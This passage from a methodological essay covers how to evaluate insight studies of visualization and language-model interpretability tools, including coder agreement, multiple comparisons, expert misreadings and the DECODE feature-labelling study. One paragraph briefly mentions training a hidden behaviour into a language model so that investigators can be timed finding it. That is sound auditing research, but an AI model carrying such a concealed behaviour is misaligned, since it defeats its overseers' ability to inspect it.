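Scoring insights per hour can reverse the ranking again. If A's users took half an hour and B's took an hour, A produced 36 points an hour and B produced 20. But short sessions are hard to interpret. People may stop early because the tool quickly showed them everything they wanted, or because they have given up, as the HCE users with the lupus data did within 20 minutes.

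Evaluators also have to decide how to count an insight that several people report. Saraiya and colleagues found that participants with the same tool and dataset reported very similar insights. If six people each report the same eight facts, the total is 48 insights, but only eight are distinct. The total is useful for estimating what a typical user will get from a tool. The number of distinct insights may matter more for a tool that many researchers will use to study the same model.

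All of these are reasonable ways to score a tool, so an evaluator who chooses among them after seeing the results can often find one that favours the tool they built. They can prevent this by writing down the main measure before coding begins.

### Whether two coders agree

An insight score is also only as good as the coders' judgement. To check it, two people can code the same recording without consulting each other. Suppose they classify 100 utterances as insights or not:

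| | Coder B: insight | Coder B: not an insight |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: insight | 40 | 15 |
| Coder A: not an insight | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 70 of the 100, but they would have agreed on many of these by chance. Each coder calls 55% of the utterances insights. If they had handed out labels at random at that rate, both would have said "insight" 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the time, and both would have said "not an insight" 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 50.5%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from chance towards perfect agreement:

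κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.39 is fairly low. Both coders counted 55 insights but disagreed about which utterances qualified, so comparing their totals would not have revealed the problem. The session has 40 insights if the evaluator keeps only the utterances that both coders accepted, and 70 if one coder's vote is enough.

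Raw agreement is especially misleading when insights are rare. Suppose that, of 100 utterances, both coders accept five, both reject 85, and each accepts five that the other rejects. They agree 90% of the time, but mostly on utterances that are obviously not insights, and kappa is only about 0.44.

Domain value is harder to agree on because coders choose between several scores. In *An Insight- and Task-based Methodology for Evaluating Spatiotemporal Visual Analytics* (2014), Gomez, Guo and colleagues had two coders score 96 sets of written observations, giving two points for each new claim and one for each new piece of supporting data. The coders' totals correlated strongly (0.87), but they matched exactly on only 36 of the 96 sets and were within two points on 81. Two points is a large difference here, since the average total for each combination of display and dataset was between about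 three and six.

Correlation can hide this kind of disagreement. If one coder always scored insights two points higher than the other, the correlation would be 1 even though they never gave the same score. This would barely affect a comparison of tools if both coders scored everything, but it would bias the comparison if each coder scored a different tool.

Gomez and colleagues complain that some insight studies do not make clear whether more than one person assigned the domain values, or how well the coders agreed. In the study of gene tools, Saraiya and colleagues had one biology expert rate domain value and two experts judge correctness together, which leaves no independent ratings to compare. Coders may also favour a tool if they know which insights came from it. Removing the tools' names and mixing the insights together before rating helps reduce this bias.

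### What people mean by "insight"

Better instructions can make coders more consistent, but the researchers who write them disagree about what an insight is. In *Toward measuring visualization insight*, North (2006) considered whether controlled experiments can measure insight, and described insight as complex, deep, qualitative, unexpected and relevant. This description is much more demanding than the 2005 definition, which North co-wrote. Of the remarks in the invented session, only the idea about obligation comes close to fitting the 2006 description, and even that was not entirely unexpected.

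In *Defining Insight for Visual Analytics* (2009), Chang, Ziemkiewicz and colleagues argue that researchers use "insight" to mean two different things. Cognitive scientists use it for the sudden "aha" moment of seeing how to solve a problem. In one laboratory puzzle, people look for a word that forms a compound with each of "boot", "summer" and "ground" (the answer is "camp"). About half the time, participants report that the answer to such a puzzle came suddenly after several failed attempts. Visualization researchers mostly use "insight" for a piece of knowledge that someone has gained, whether suddenly or gradually.

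The two meanings of insight call for different measurements. People often cannot describe the thinking that led to an "aha" moment, so a think-aloud recording may capture the answer but not how the tool helped. Chang and colleagues suggest identifying these moments from brain activity and using ordinary user studies to measure accumulated knowledge. They also hypothesize, but do not test, that knowledge makes "aha" moments more likely because people need existing knowledge to rearrange. If so, a browser that helps researchers collect modest observations could lead indirectly to a breakthrough.

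In *To score or not to score?*, Smuc, Mayr and colleagues (2009) object to counting insights. They wanted to improve two charts they were designing for consultants who plan staff schedules. Their five participants, two experts and three people with some experience of data analysis, had more insights with the Multi Scale Plot than with the Cycle Plot, but the designers could not tell from this what to change. They concluded that they should treat insight as a gradual process and study how one observation leads to another.

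Smuc and colleagues separated insights about the data from insights about the tool, such as working out that greener cells meant fewer assignments. Tool insights often came just before related data insights. The researchers then drew a timeline for each participant, with arrows from earlier insights and prior knowledge to the insights that built on them. In the Cycle Plot timelines, nearly everybody began with the daily cycle and only later noticed trends across weeks. The researchers therefore suggested making the trends more prominent and adding a switch between the two views. The study had too few participants to prove that these changes would help, but it gave the designers specific changes to try.

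The same approach would improve the coding of the invented session. The researcher's false insight about the tool, that darker shading meant weaker activation, led to a false insight about the feature. A plain count records one error, but linking the two insights with an arrow would help the designer trace the error to the missing colour legend.

Smuc and colleagues also suspected that some of the eight characteristics measure the same thing. In their coding, deep insights tended to have high domain value and to concern details. Saraiya and colleagues, however, gave a fact about one gene as an example of a trivial observation and a broader biological pattern as a valuable one. The relationship between depth and value may therefore depend on the subject or on how coders understand the words. Until somebody measures the overlap, evaluators should be wary of presenting several high scores as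 independent evidence for a tool.

Battle and Ottley, in *What Exactly is an Insight?*, reviewed 41 papers and found four main definitions. Applied to the session about "shall" and "must", they give quite different results:

- If insights are utterances about the data, there are six. This definition is easy to apply, but somebody has to identify and check every utterance by hand.
- If insights are data facts, such as averages, trends and outliers, there are about five, one of them false. Software can calculate and check facts like these, but it cannot tell which ones matter to a researcher.
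- If insights are hypotheses, there is one. This is closer to what scientists want, but it gives the evaluator very little to count.
- If insights are links between the data and what the user already knows, the answer depends on knowledge that the researcher may never have mentioned.

Battle and Ottley consider the last definition the most comprehensive. Their companion paper, *What Do We Mean When We Say “Insight”?*, turns it into a formal scheme based on a knowledge graph, a network whose points are pieces of knowledge and whose lines are the relationships between them. The scheme distinguishes analytic knowledge, which people can derive from the dataset, from domain knowledge, which they cannot. In the example, the insight comes from connecting the browser's evidence that the feature fires on both "shall" and "must" with the researcher's knowledge that both words can express obligation.

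This describes the researcher's achievement much better than "one observation, value 5". It could also help show whether a tool failed to produce insights because the display lacked a necessary fact or because the participant lacked the knowledge to interpret it. But it requires more information than most sessions provide. Battle and Ottley point out that systems that try to record such links mostly store domain knowledge as unstructured notes, and that researchers still lack a formal way to represent what users already know.

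The broad 2005 definition still seems the most practical starting point for comparing tools. Coders can collect every observation and then separate the important ones, but if they record only hypotheses, they cannot recover the other observations later. With this definition, a claim such as "users had 20 insights" is meaningless without the coding rules, and counts from studies with different rules are not comparable.

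### Insight scores and fixed tasks

Evaluators could skip coding insights and run only fixed tasks, which take less work, if both methods always favored the same tool. North, Saraiya and Duca (2011), in *A comparison of benchmark task and insight evaluation methods for information visualization*, compared the two methods on the same visualizations. They ran separate experiments with different participants, and chose tasks complex enough to fit the same categories as the insights. According to Gomez and colleagues, the insight results supported some of the task findings and contradicted others.

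Disagreement is unsurprising because the result of a fixed-task test depends on which tasks the evaluator includes. Saraiya's thesis, *Insight-Based Studies for Pathway and Microarray Visualization Tools*, gives an example from displays that add gene measurements to diagrams of interactions inside a cell. Small charts inside each point of the diagram worked better for studying a single point or finding unusual ones, while a miniature copy of the whole diagram for each measurement worked better for seeing overall changes and picking out interesting times. A test with mostly questions about single points would therefore favour the small charts. In open-ended exploration, participants choose their own mix of questions, which may favour a different display.

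Gomez and colleagues collected both kinds of score from the same people. Their 24 participants, mostly students, used four layouts of a network of short messages from an imaginary city with an epidemic. One layout spread the points out to avoid clutter, and the others arranged them by place, by time or by both. Half the participants saw a dataset of 139 messages, and half saw one of 999.

With each layout, participants answered four search questions, such as where somebody had posted a particular message. They then explored freely for at least three minutes and wrote down evidence about the outbreak. The order of the layouts varied between participants. This mattered because people explored the same data four times and had more to report at first. Their scores were significantly higher in the first exploration than in the third or fourth.

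The search questions were easy, with 96% of answers correct, and neither accuracy nor speed differed significantly between layouts. The layouts also had no significant overall effect on insight scores, although their ranking seemed to change with the size of the dataset. Arranging messages by both time and place gave the highest average score with the small dataset (about 6.0) and the lowest with the large one (about 3.3). The interaction between layout and dataset size had a p-value of 0.035, which is weak evidence in a study that tested many effects.

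The layouts differed most clearly in participants' opinions of them. Participants rated the uncluttered layout much less helpful for understanding the data than the other three, but their insight scores with it were close to average. Either people misjudged how much the layout helped, or the scoring missed something they valued. Gomez and colleagues awarded points for new claims and supporting messages, so a participant could score well by listing many examples without understanding how the disease spread.

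Combining the methods saves time, but the two parts can affect each other. A search question may lead a participant to a message that they later report as an insight. Gomez and colleagues tried to prevent this by using simple questions that were unlikely to produce insights. Changes in layout also confused at least one participant, who wrote during the fourth exploration that the outbreak "Seems more over the place this time", although the data had not changed.

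### Reducing the work of coding

Saraiya and colleagues acknowledge that capturing and coding insights takes a lot of time. Experts who rate the insights also cannot take part in the study, which is a serious obstacle for interpretability research, where few people can judge whether an observation about a model's internals is important. Saraiya and colleagues suggest that participants could report their own insights.

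*Understanding Expert Exploration in EHR Visualization Tools* (Assor and Fekete, 2025) presents a study design in which participants do some of the rating themselves. The study concerns ParcoursVis, a tool for exploring the paths that millions of patients take through medical care. After 40 minutes of free exploration, the participant and the experimenter review the insights together and reword them to make them easier to code. The participant then rates each insight for confidence, domain value and actionability, meaning how far it could lead to a decision or a change in practice.

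Participants may know better than an outsider what would be useful in their own work. But self-ratings are risky as the only measure. Some people rate more generously than others, and if they happen to use tool A, it will appear to produce better insights. People may also give high ratings to please the toolmaker, as Dell and colleagues' experiments with identical videos suggest. If participants reword their insights with the experimenter, the experimenter can also influence the wording, and a hesitant remark can become a confident claim. An evaluator should keep the original recording so that others can check the changes.

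The ParcoursVis protocol includes a check on the self-ratings. Two senior emergency physicians who did not take part in the exploration will independently rate the insights, with names and duplicates removed. Participants will then rate the insights from the whole group. This would show whether people overrate their own observations and whether the experts agree with each other. The check still requires two experts, but they would read a short list instead of watching hours of recordings.

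So far, Assor and Fekete have tried only the exploration session, with two physicians. They have not collected the outside ratings, so they don't yet know whether self-ratings can replace expert ratings. The pilot produced few insights. Both physicians found it hard to form useful ones because the data lacked context, such as what patients in the "Waiting Area" were waiting for. Starting the exploration immediately after the training was also too abrupt, so the researchers plan to separate the two by days or weeks.

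A language model could split a transcript into remarks, remove duplicates and suggest a code for each insight. To test this, an evaluator can have two people independently code a sample of sessions, calculate kappa between the model and each person, and compare the results with the kappa between the two people. If the two people reach only 0.39, a model that agrees with them equally well has only matched an unreliable procedure, and the evaluator should improve the coding rules first.

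This check has to cover each tool separately. Suppose the users of two feature browsers each have 20 insights per session, but users of browser B often point at the screen and say things like "and again here". A model that reads only the transcript might find 18 insights for browser A and 14 for browser B, which would be a false difference between the tools. Across all the sessions, it would find 80% of the insights, which could look acceptable.

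A model may also be better at some parts of the scheme than others. The models that He, Vuong and Jacucci trained on interaction logs identified an insight's category better than they distinguished overviews from details. A language model reading speech has different information and could do better or worse, so the evaluator needs a separate kappa for each characteristic.

Correctness is the riskiest judgement to hand over to a model. A model given only Arabic devotional snippets could repeat the mistaken explanation on Neuronpedia about spiritual enlightenment and mark a participant's false insight as correct. Running the model again, or adding a second model given the same snippets, might produce perfect agreement on the wrong answer.

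## Checking whether reported insights are true

Coders often check very little before marking an insight as correct. In the scheme that Saraiya and colleagues used for gene data, an insight is correct if the participant read the display properly. But a researcher who sees only Arabic prayers on a feature's page and concludes that the feature represents prayer may be wrong despite reading the page properly. Evaluators need evidence from outside the page to check that conclusion.

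### Why features have no answer key

An evaluator can check a claim about a census map against the census, but has no similar reference for the features of a language model. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual substitute. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, and a language model then scores how well the explanation separates those texts from others. Different models often write contradictory explanations of the same feature, and different scoring methods can rate the same explanation differently. If the same misconception affects both the explanation and its score, nobody may notice.

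A tidy set of examples can mislead people too. One feature that Kim and colleagues studied fires on words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but it appears not to fire on "state", which activates a different feature. Anyone reading only the first feature's examples would probably conclude that it stands for words beginning with "sta". Each feature's explanation matched its own examples, and an expert spotted the exception only because the DECODE software displayed the two features together.

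### Patterns that are only chance

Insights can also be false because the pattern behind them is a coincidence. Zgraggen (2018), in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, illustrates this with an invented charity that sends its donors a different gift each year. About half of new donors normally give again. An employee looks at ten years of charts and sees nothing unusual except in 2016, when the gift was a USB drive and clearly more than half gave again. The employee concludes that the drives made donors more loyal, but Zgraggen had generated all the data at random, with no link between gifts and loyalty.

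The employee has run into the multiple-comparisons problem. A statistical test typically accepts a pattern if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Somebody who makes a single comparison in random data therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If someone makes 20 independent comparisons at the 0.05 significance level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false positive is about 0.64. Looking at a chart and thinking "that's different" is an informal version of the same test, so the risk also grows as people look at more charts.

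In the charity example, a test of the 2016 data alone gives a p-value of 0.028, which seems to confirm the insight. When a colleague corrects for all ten comparisons, the p-value rises to 0.306. Another colleague suggests sending the drives again and testing the new data, which show no significant effect.

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people report false patterns. The researchers gave 28 university students a tool for making bar charts and heat maps, along with data about either the customers of a fictional shopping site or the participants in a fictional sleep study. The students, who had all taken at least introductory statistics, had up to 15 minutes to write down "any reliable observations" about the wider population the data represented.

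The researchers generated a new dataset for each student. They paired the attributes at random, made the two attributes in each pair correlated, and left everything else unrelated. This let them check almost any claim. If a claim was too complicated to check from the pairings, such as one about the average age of married people, they generated 100 million records in the same way and tested it on those.

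The students reported 155 insights, and 92 of them (59%) were false. The published figure of over 60% is the average of the students' individual error rates. In 91 of the 92 errors, the student claimed a pattern that did not exist. When students said there was no pattern, they were right in 35 of 36 cases.

Zgraggen warns that these error rates could differ greatly with other users, tools and datasets. The shopping dataset had 12 attributes, which made 66 possible pairs, and only six of those were related. Somebody who claimed links at random would have been wrong about 91% of the time. The related pairs were also chosen at random, so common sense didn't help. A student might reasonably expect stress to affect sleep in a dataset where the two had no connection.

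The experiment also did not vary how many charts the students looked at, so it cannot show that multiple comparisons caused most of the errors. The students may simply have treated every visible difference as real. A follow-up analysis gives better evidence. The researchers replayed each session with the student, using eye-tracking recordings to work out what the student had compared. They found 620 comparisons that the students had made but not reported, or four for every reported insight. The researchers then translated the insights into statistical tests and tried several ways of checking them.

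| Method of checking | Correct judgements | False patterns among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (the students' own judgement) | 38% | 74% |
| Test on the same data, correcting only for reported insights | 92% | 11% |
| Test on new data | 96% | 5% |
| Test on the same data, correcting for all comparisons | 97% | 6% |

The figures are averages across students. Even the flawed test on the same data removed most of the false patterns, which means much of the original problem was students taking weak evidence too seriously. But the tests were supposed to keep false patterns to about 5% of those accepted, and ignoring the unreported comparisons roughly doubled that share.

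An interpretability tool can make far more comparisons than its user does. Suppose a tool tests all 6,144 features in Kerrigan and colleagues' autoencoder for a link with the classifier's mistakes. If none has a link, about 307 will still pass a 5% test. The user may open only the top-ranked feature, and the interaction log will then record a single click. An evaluator correcting for multiple comparisons therefore has to count the software's comparisons as well as the user's.

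The display can also affect how cautious people are. Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, describe experiments by Nguyen and colleagues that showed novices either individual data points or only averages. Those who saw individual points were less than a fifth as likely to mention an effect without giving its size. They were also more sensitive to whether they had 50 records or 1,000. A later experiment, *Odds and insights*, found that showing uncertainty can reduce false discoveries. This suggests that a feature browser should show how much a feature's activation varies, as well as its average.

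Hullman and Gelman also complain that researchers rarely ask people how strongly they believe their insights. Without this, an evaluator cannot tell a confident false claim from a passing thought that the participant would have checked before using it. About a quarter of the students in Zgraggen's study said at some point that they would want to verify an insight with a statistical test.

### When experts misread interpretability displays

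Kaur, Nori and colleagues found in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) that expressions of confidence are not much use without a check on correctness. They studied two tools already popular with data scientists. InterpretML fits a model made of separate curves, one for each input, and displays them. SHAP divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs. Both tools help people understand models that predict from tables of data. These models are much simpler than today's language models.

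Kaur and colleagues observed 11 people at a large technology company, including data scientists and machine-learning researchers, as they used one of the tools to inspect a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. The researchers had altered the training data to include four common faults:

- They replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age, as if somebody had filled in missing values carelessly. Four participants noticed a problem.
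- They gave one type of employer three different names. One participant noticed.
- They included education twice, in different forms. Three participants noticed.
- They grouped working hours into arbitrary ranges. Three participants noticed.

Participants caught the planted faults only 11 times out of a possible 44, although Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They did better on two other issues that the researchers raised through direct questions. Ten recognized a problem with applying a model trained on 1994 data to the present, and eight realized that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues.

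The false ages created a spike in the predictions at 38. One participant saw it and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The display was accurate, because the model had learned to predict higher incomes at that age. But the participant mistakenly treated the spike as a believable fact about income instead of a reason to inspect the data. On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

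In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, Kaur and colleagues gave about half the participants charts with rearranged labels, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Participants who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But the researchers detected no difference between the groups in how reasonable they found the explanations, how often they mentioned suspicions, or how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready. More experienced data scientists were less susceptible to the altered charts.

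Everyone in both studies used an interpretability tool, so the results cannot show whether people would have found more or fewer faults without one. However, they do show that an evaluator should not use participants' confidence as a measure of their accuracy.

### Planting the answer

Kaur and colleagues could count missed faults because they had planted the faults themselves. Visualization researchers have also used planted ground truth in contests. According to *Promoting Insight-Based Evaluation of Visualizations*, the InfoVis contests held from 2003 to 2005 asked teams to report the insights they gained from exploring data. In *Benchmark Datasets, Tasks and Results*, Fekete, Plaisant and Tafreshi list five contest datasets from 2003 to 2006 and mark only one, a fictional detective story called "A tale of Alterwood", as including ground truth.

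The organizers of the 2007 Visual Analytics Science and Technology (VAST) contest also invented a case, described in *Evaluating Visual Analytics at the 2007 VAST Symposium* (Plaisant, Grinstein and colleagues, 2008). They hid threats in a collection of synthetic data, and teams had about four months to look for evidence of illegal and possibly terrorist activity using visual analysis tools. Teams had to describe the situation, identify the documents behind their hypotheses and recommend further investigations. They also had to submit screenshots and a video highlighting the insights that their tools had provided.

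In this kind of contest, judges can compare the findings of a long, open-ended investigation with a definite answer. The datasets can also be reused. Most benchmarks in the Visual Analytics Benchmarks Repository come with a solution, according to its *About Us* page, so evaluators can calculate how accurate an answer is.

A correct answer shows that a team found the planted threat, but it is weaker evidence that the team's tool helped. A skilled team may solve the case despite poor software, especially with four months to work around its faults. An evaluator would have to randomly assign tools to comparable teams to separate the tool's effect from the team's skill. The planted facts might also be easier to find than natural ones, particularly if the organizers wrote a story whose clues fit neatly together.

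Planting known patterns is a less effective way to check insights about a language model than insights about a synthetic table. Zgraggen and colleagues used datasets that contained only planted relationships and random noise, so they could identify both false claims and missed patterns. An evaluator can train a hidden behaviour into a language model and time how long investigators take to find it, but the model will also have learned many other things that nobody has catalogued. If an investigator reports ten observations and one matches the planted behaviour, the evaluator doesn't know how many of the other nine are false.

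### Changing something and testing a prediction

A researcher can check those other nine observations by making predictions from them and running experiments on the model. In the invented session about "shall" and "must", the researcher suspected that a feature represented obligation, and predicted that it would fire on "have to" in a text message. To test this, the researcher could write 20 messages that express an obligation and 20 similar ones that don't. If the feature fires on 17 of the first group and two of the second, the result supports the idea, because none of the messages is a legal text. If it fires on three of the first group and two of the second, the feature probably does not represent obligation in general.

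This also helps with multiple comparisons, because a researcher can give a language model new text immediately, whereas the charity had to wait a year for new donors. If the researcher writes down a prediction first and then tests it on text that played no part in forming it, this resembles Zgraggen's test on new data. A researcher who tests many ideas still has to correct for the number of tests. Many tools don't make it easy to test new text, though. One expert who tried DECODE wanted to enter text to see whether a feature would fire on it, but the software offered only fixed examples.

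New text can show what activates a feature, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the researcher has to intervene on the feature, as Bricken and colleagues did when they removed their Arabic feature. The researcher might predict that removing the obligation feature would make the model less likely to continue a contract with "shall" but would barely affect unrelated text. The prediction about unrelated text matters because removing almost anything from a network could make its output somewhat worse. The researcher could also remove an unrelated feature that is equally active, to see how much of the change is general damage.

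A successful intervention is stronger evidence than any number of matching snippets, since it shows that the feature affects the model's behaviour in the cases tested. But the researcher's description of the feature may still be wrong. If removing a feature makes "shall" less likely in a contract, the feature might represent obligation or formal legal language. To choose between these descriptions, the researcher needs a case where they predict different results, such as an informal message about having to do the washing-up. A failed prediction can also be ambiguous, because another part of the model may carry the same information and compensate for the feature's removal.

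### Asking independent experts

Designing experiments takes time, and a model can have many thousands of features, so evaluators may instead ask several experts to judge an insight independently and measure how much they agree. Disagreement can reveal unclear categories and careless judgments. But experts who all see the same misleading snippets may make the same mistake, so agreement is weaker evidence that an insight is true than a successful prediction is.

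DECODE shows both the benefits and the difficulties of relying on experts. Kim and colleagues designed it to help researchers find features whose automatic explanations are unreliable. They applied it to all 16,384 features from an autoencoder trained on one layer of Gemma-2-9b, a Google language model. For each feature, DECODE shows texts that activate it, explanations written by three language models, and automatic scores for those explanations. Experts sort the features into five categories:

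- Well-Explained: the explanations match the pattern in the texts.
- Missed Syntax: the explanations leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
- Missed Context: the explanations leave out a shared topic, subject area or tone.
- Noisy Activation: the texts have no coherent pattern to explain.
- Incoherent Splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily, as with "sta" and "state".

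Three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability each attended a three-hour session, which included a tutorial and about two hours of labelling features. DECODE first suggested typical examples and later ones that were difficult for its classifier. Each researcher assigned final categories by hand to between 85 and 106 features, less than 1% of the total. A classifier trained on that researcher's labels then labelled the rest.

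In all three sessions, 45–51% of features were classified as Well-Explained and 43–46% as Noisy. This suggests that most of the failures came from the autoencoder and that better-written explanations would not fix them. The experts' results differed much more on the rarer problems. The final number of Missed Syntax features ranged from 70 to 1,187, depending on whose labels trained the classifier.

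#### Scoring the labels

To assess the labels, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorized by hand. One author and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled these features independently. The author then read the model's reasons and chose the final labels without seeing the experts' answers. This took about eight hours.

Kim and colleagues compared the labels with this reference set using a measure called macro-F1. For each category, precision is the share of features given that label that belong there, and recall is the share of features belonging there that received the label. F1 combines them:

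F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90 of 100 features are Well-Explained and ten are Noisy. Somebody who labels all 100 as Well-Explained is right 90% of the time. Their F1 is about 0.95 for Well-Explained but zero for Noisy, because they found none of the noisy features, so their macro-F1 is only 0.47.

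| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic baseline using fixed score thresholds | 0.36 |
| One expert, with hand-made and classifier labels combined | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, classifier labels only | 0.23–0.29 |
| One expert, hand-made labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Individual experts seem to have barely beaten the automatic baseline, but they made different mistakes. The baseline identified only 10% of the noisy features and labeled 58% of them Well-Explained. The experts' combined labels identified 67–87% of the noisy features but missed more of the well-explained ones. For a researcher who wants to avoid relying on a false explanation, the experts' labels would be much safer than the baseline's, despite the similar scores.

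Most of the improvement from about 0.4 to 0.62 came from replacing classifier labels with human ones, rather than from experts being more accurate when they pool their judgements. Every feature in the reference set had a hand-made label from at least one expert, so combining all three experts' labels left no need for the classifier's. The pooled score was no better than the experts' separate scores for their hand-made labels, although each of those scores covered a different set of features.

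Only 33 features had hand-made labels from more than one expert, so a majority vote could correct little. Across all three sessions, Kim and colleagues found a net gain of 158 correct labels from replacing classifier labels and nine from voting. Agreement between experts was moderate to substantial, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.66, but any two experts had categorized only 16 to 25 of the same features by hand. The study therefore gives much better evidence for having people inspect more features than for having several people inspect the same one.

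The classifier's low scores may also exaggerate how badly it did on ordinary features, because DECODE deliberately asked the experts about many ambiguous cases, and those cases made up much of the reference set. Small differences in the scores are unreliable because some categories are rare. Only 11 of the reference features were Missed Context, so one more correct label in that category could raise macro-F1 by 0.01 or 0.02, which is at least as much as the 0.01 by which the weakest individual expert beat the baseline.

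A more basic limitation is that the reference labels are themselves opinions. One person who had helped create the system chose the final labels with advice from a language model, and both worked from the same evidence that DECODE showed the experts. If the displayed texts misrepresented a feature, the reference label could be wrong in the same way as an expert's. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the set reflects the author's interpretation of the categories and is not independent ground truth. A score of 0.62 measures how well the experts matched that interpretation. Running interventions on a random sample of the features would help show how often the interpretation was right.

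#### Reading the explanation first

The order in which experts read the evidence also affected their judgements. DECODE groups similar phrases from the three automatic explanations to show where they agree. One expert read these phrases before the texts. For one feature, the phrase was "missing", so the expert looked for that idea, found few matches and decided that the explanation needed revision. The expert later looked more closely, found wordings such as "citation omitted" and changed the label to Well-Explained. The same expert reversed two other labels in a similar way.

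This is an example of anchoring, in which early information has too much influence on later judgements. The other two experts usually formed their own idea from the texts first, and Kim and colleagues did not see the problem in their sessions. With only three people, the difference could have had other causes. The expert who read the explanations first scored highest for hand-made labels (0.65), so the habit did not obviously make the final labels worse.

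Kim and colleagues recommend that tools make users look at the evidence before showing them where the explanations agree. Evaluators can take the same precaution when experts check participants' insights, by having each expert write down what they think the feature represents before seeing the participant's claim. The author who settled the reference labels similarly labelled the features before reading the language model's reasons, but those reasons could still have influenced the final decision when the author and the model disagreed.

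## Following experts for weeks or months

A researcher who notices something odd in a feature browser may need days to test it and months to work out why it matters. An evaluator who leaves after two hours sees only the noticing. Shneiderman and Plaisant designed their long-term case studies to capture the rest. The full name is multi-dimensional in-depth long-term case study, or MILC, and each part of it describes something the evaluator has to do:

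- Multi-dimensional: the evaluator combines observations, interviews, surveys and automatic logs.
- In-depth: the evaluator works closely enough with the experts to become a partner or assistant in their research.
- Long-term: the study begins with training and continues until people know the tool well enough to change how they work.
- Case study: the evaluator reports in detail on a few individuals who are working on their own problems in their usual surroundings.

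Case-study researchers also write down rival explanations before they start. If a study of a feature browser gets a good result, the browser may have led people to features they would have overlooked. But they might have found the same features with their old scripts, or succeeded because an engineer visited every week to help.

### How to run one

The evaluator starts with a narrow question about particular parts of the tool. Ordinary usability tests should come before the long-term study, because experts won't spend months on software that can't import their data or save their work.

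Shneiderman and Plaisant recommend finding three to five experts with different backgrounds who will cooperate for several weeks to several months. The experts don't all have to start at once, since the evaluator can use problems with the first person's training to improve the second person's. The evaluator then documents the exact version of the tool and the method it will replace or supplement.

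Before anyone uses the tool, the evaluator also decides what would count as professional success. For a scientist, this might be submitting a paper. If the real goal is years away, such as a new drug, the evaluator has to define smaller steps towards it. In later guidance from HCIL, the University of Maryland laboratory where the method began, participants define success themselves (*Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*). This makes it harder for a toolmaker to choose a goal that the tool is sure to meet.

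Training in HCIL's studies takes an hour to a week. It is meant to make participants skilled users, so it goes well beyond the 15-minute tutorial in Saraiya and colleagues' comparison of gene tools. Visits are long and frequent at first, perhaps a few hours every day or week, and later get shorter or are replaced by phone calls. At each visit, the evaluator asks what the expert has learned, which other tools they used (including pencil and paper) and whom they worked with, and writes up the answers immediately.

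Between visits, the tool logs which functions the experts use and which datasets they open. The experts also keep a diary of insights, problems and frustrations. Many researchers are reluctant to record their experiences, so Shneiderman and Plaisant suggest giving them an attractive notebook to keep on the desk as a reminder. The evaluator should also tell the experts to use whatever program suits the task best, because otherwise they may use the new tool just to please its makers.

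Some experts never operate the tool themselves and instead direct a member of the research team who does, much as in pair analytics. HCIL calls this "chauffeur mode". It lets a team study a prototype before fixing all its usability problems, but researchers have to disclose it in their report, because such a study doesn't show that the expert could use the tool alone.

The toolmakers may change the software during the study to meet users' needs, or convert an awkward file by hand. In *Evaluation of Visualization Systems with Long-term Case Studies*, Preim and Joshi separate an early-use stage, in which the makers still fix things, from a mature-use stage, in which they leave the tool alone. That way, if people's habits change during the mature-use stage, a new version of the tool cannot be the reason.

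Finally, the evaluator reports the failures as well as the successes, and asks the participants to check the report. HCIL notes that individual studies often fail because the tool doesn't suit the data, the expert has to collect more data, or the expert's employer gives them other work. Participants with confidential data can still take part if the report describes their work in general terms and they review it before release. This would matter for a team studying an unreleased model.

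### Three scientists and a ranking tool

The Hierarchical Clustering Explorer (HCE) had the lowest total insight value of the five gene tools that Saraiya and colleagues compared. *Knowledge Discovery in High-Dimensional Data* (Seo and Shneiderman, 2006) reports on people who had longer to learn a newer version. This version could rank every chart of a dataset by a property such as correlation strength or the size of the biggest gap between values, so users could start with the most unusual ones.

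Five researchers started the study. One left after changing jobs, and another stopped because they and the evaluators expected different things from it. Seo, one of HCE's developers, met the other three every week for four to six weeks. He planned 30 minutes for each meeting, but most lasted more than an hour.

| Participant | Main finding | Status when the paper appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biologist | A gene that was consistently less active in one type of immune cell than in two other types of blood cell, and so might help to tell them apart | The biologist was still following it up |
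| Statistician | An association between variants of the gene AKT1 and body composition in men | Under review at the journal *Science* |
| Meteorologist | An unexpected curved relationship between two measurements of cloud cover | Possibly a measurement error |

Shneiderman and Plaisant credit all three users with important scientific discoveries. Seo and Shneiderman's own account gives less support for this, since the findings were promising but none had yet passed an independent check.

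The meteorologist's finding would have done very well in a two-hour insight study because it was unexpected and specific. An expert might have given it a 4 or 5 for domain value. But after investigating further, the meteorologist began to suspect that the cloud-detection algorithm overestimated the amount of cloud close to the sun, which also needed testing. If he was right, the curve on the chart came from the measurements and not from the weather, though his discovery could lead to a better algorithm.

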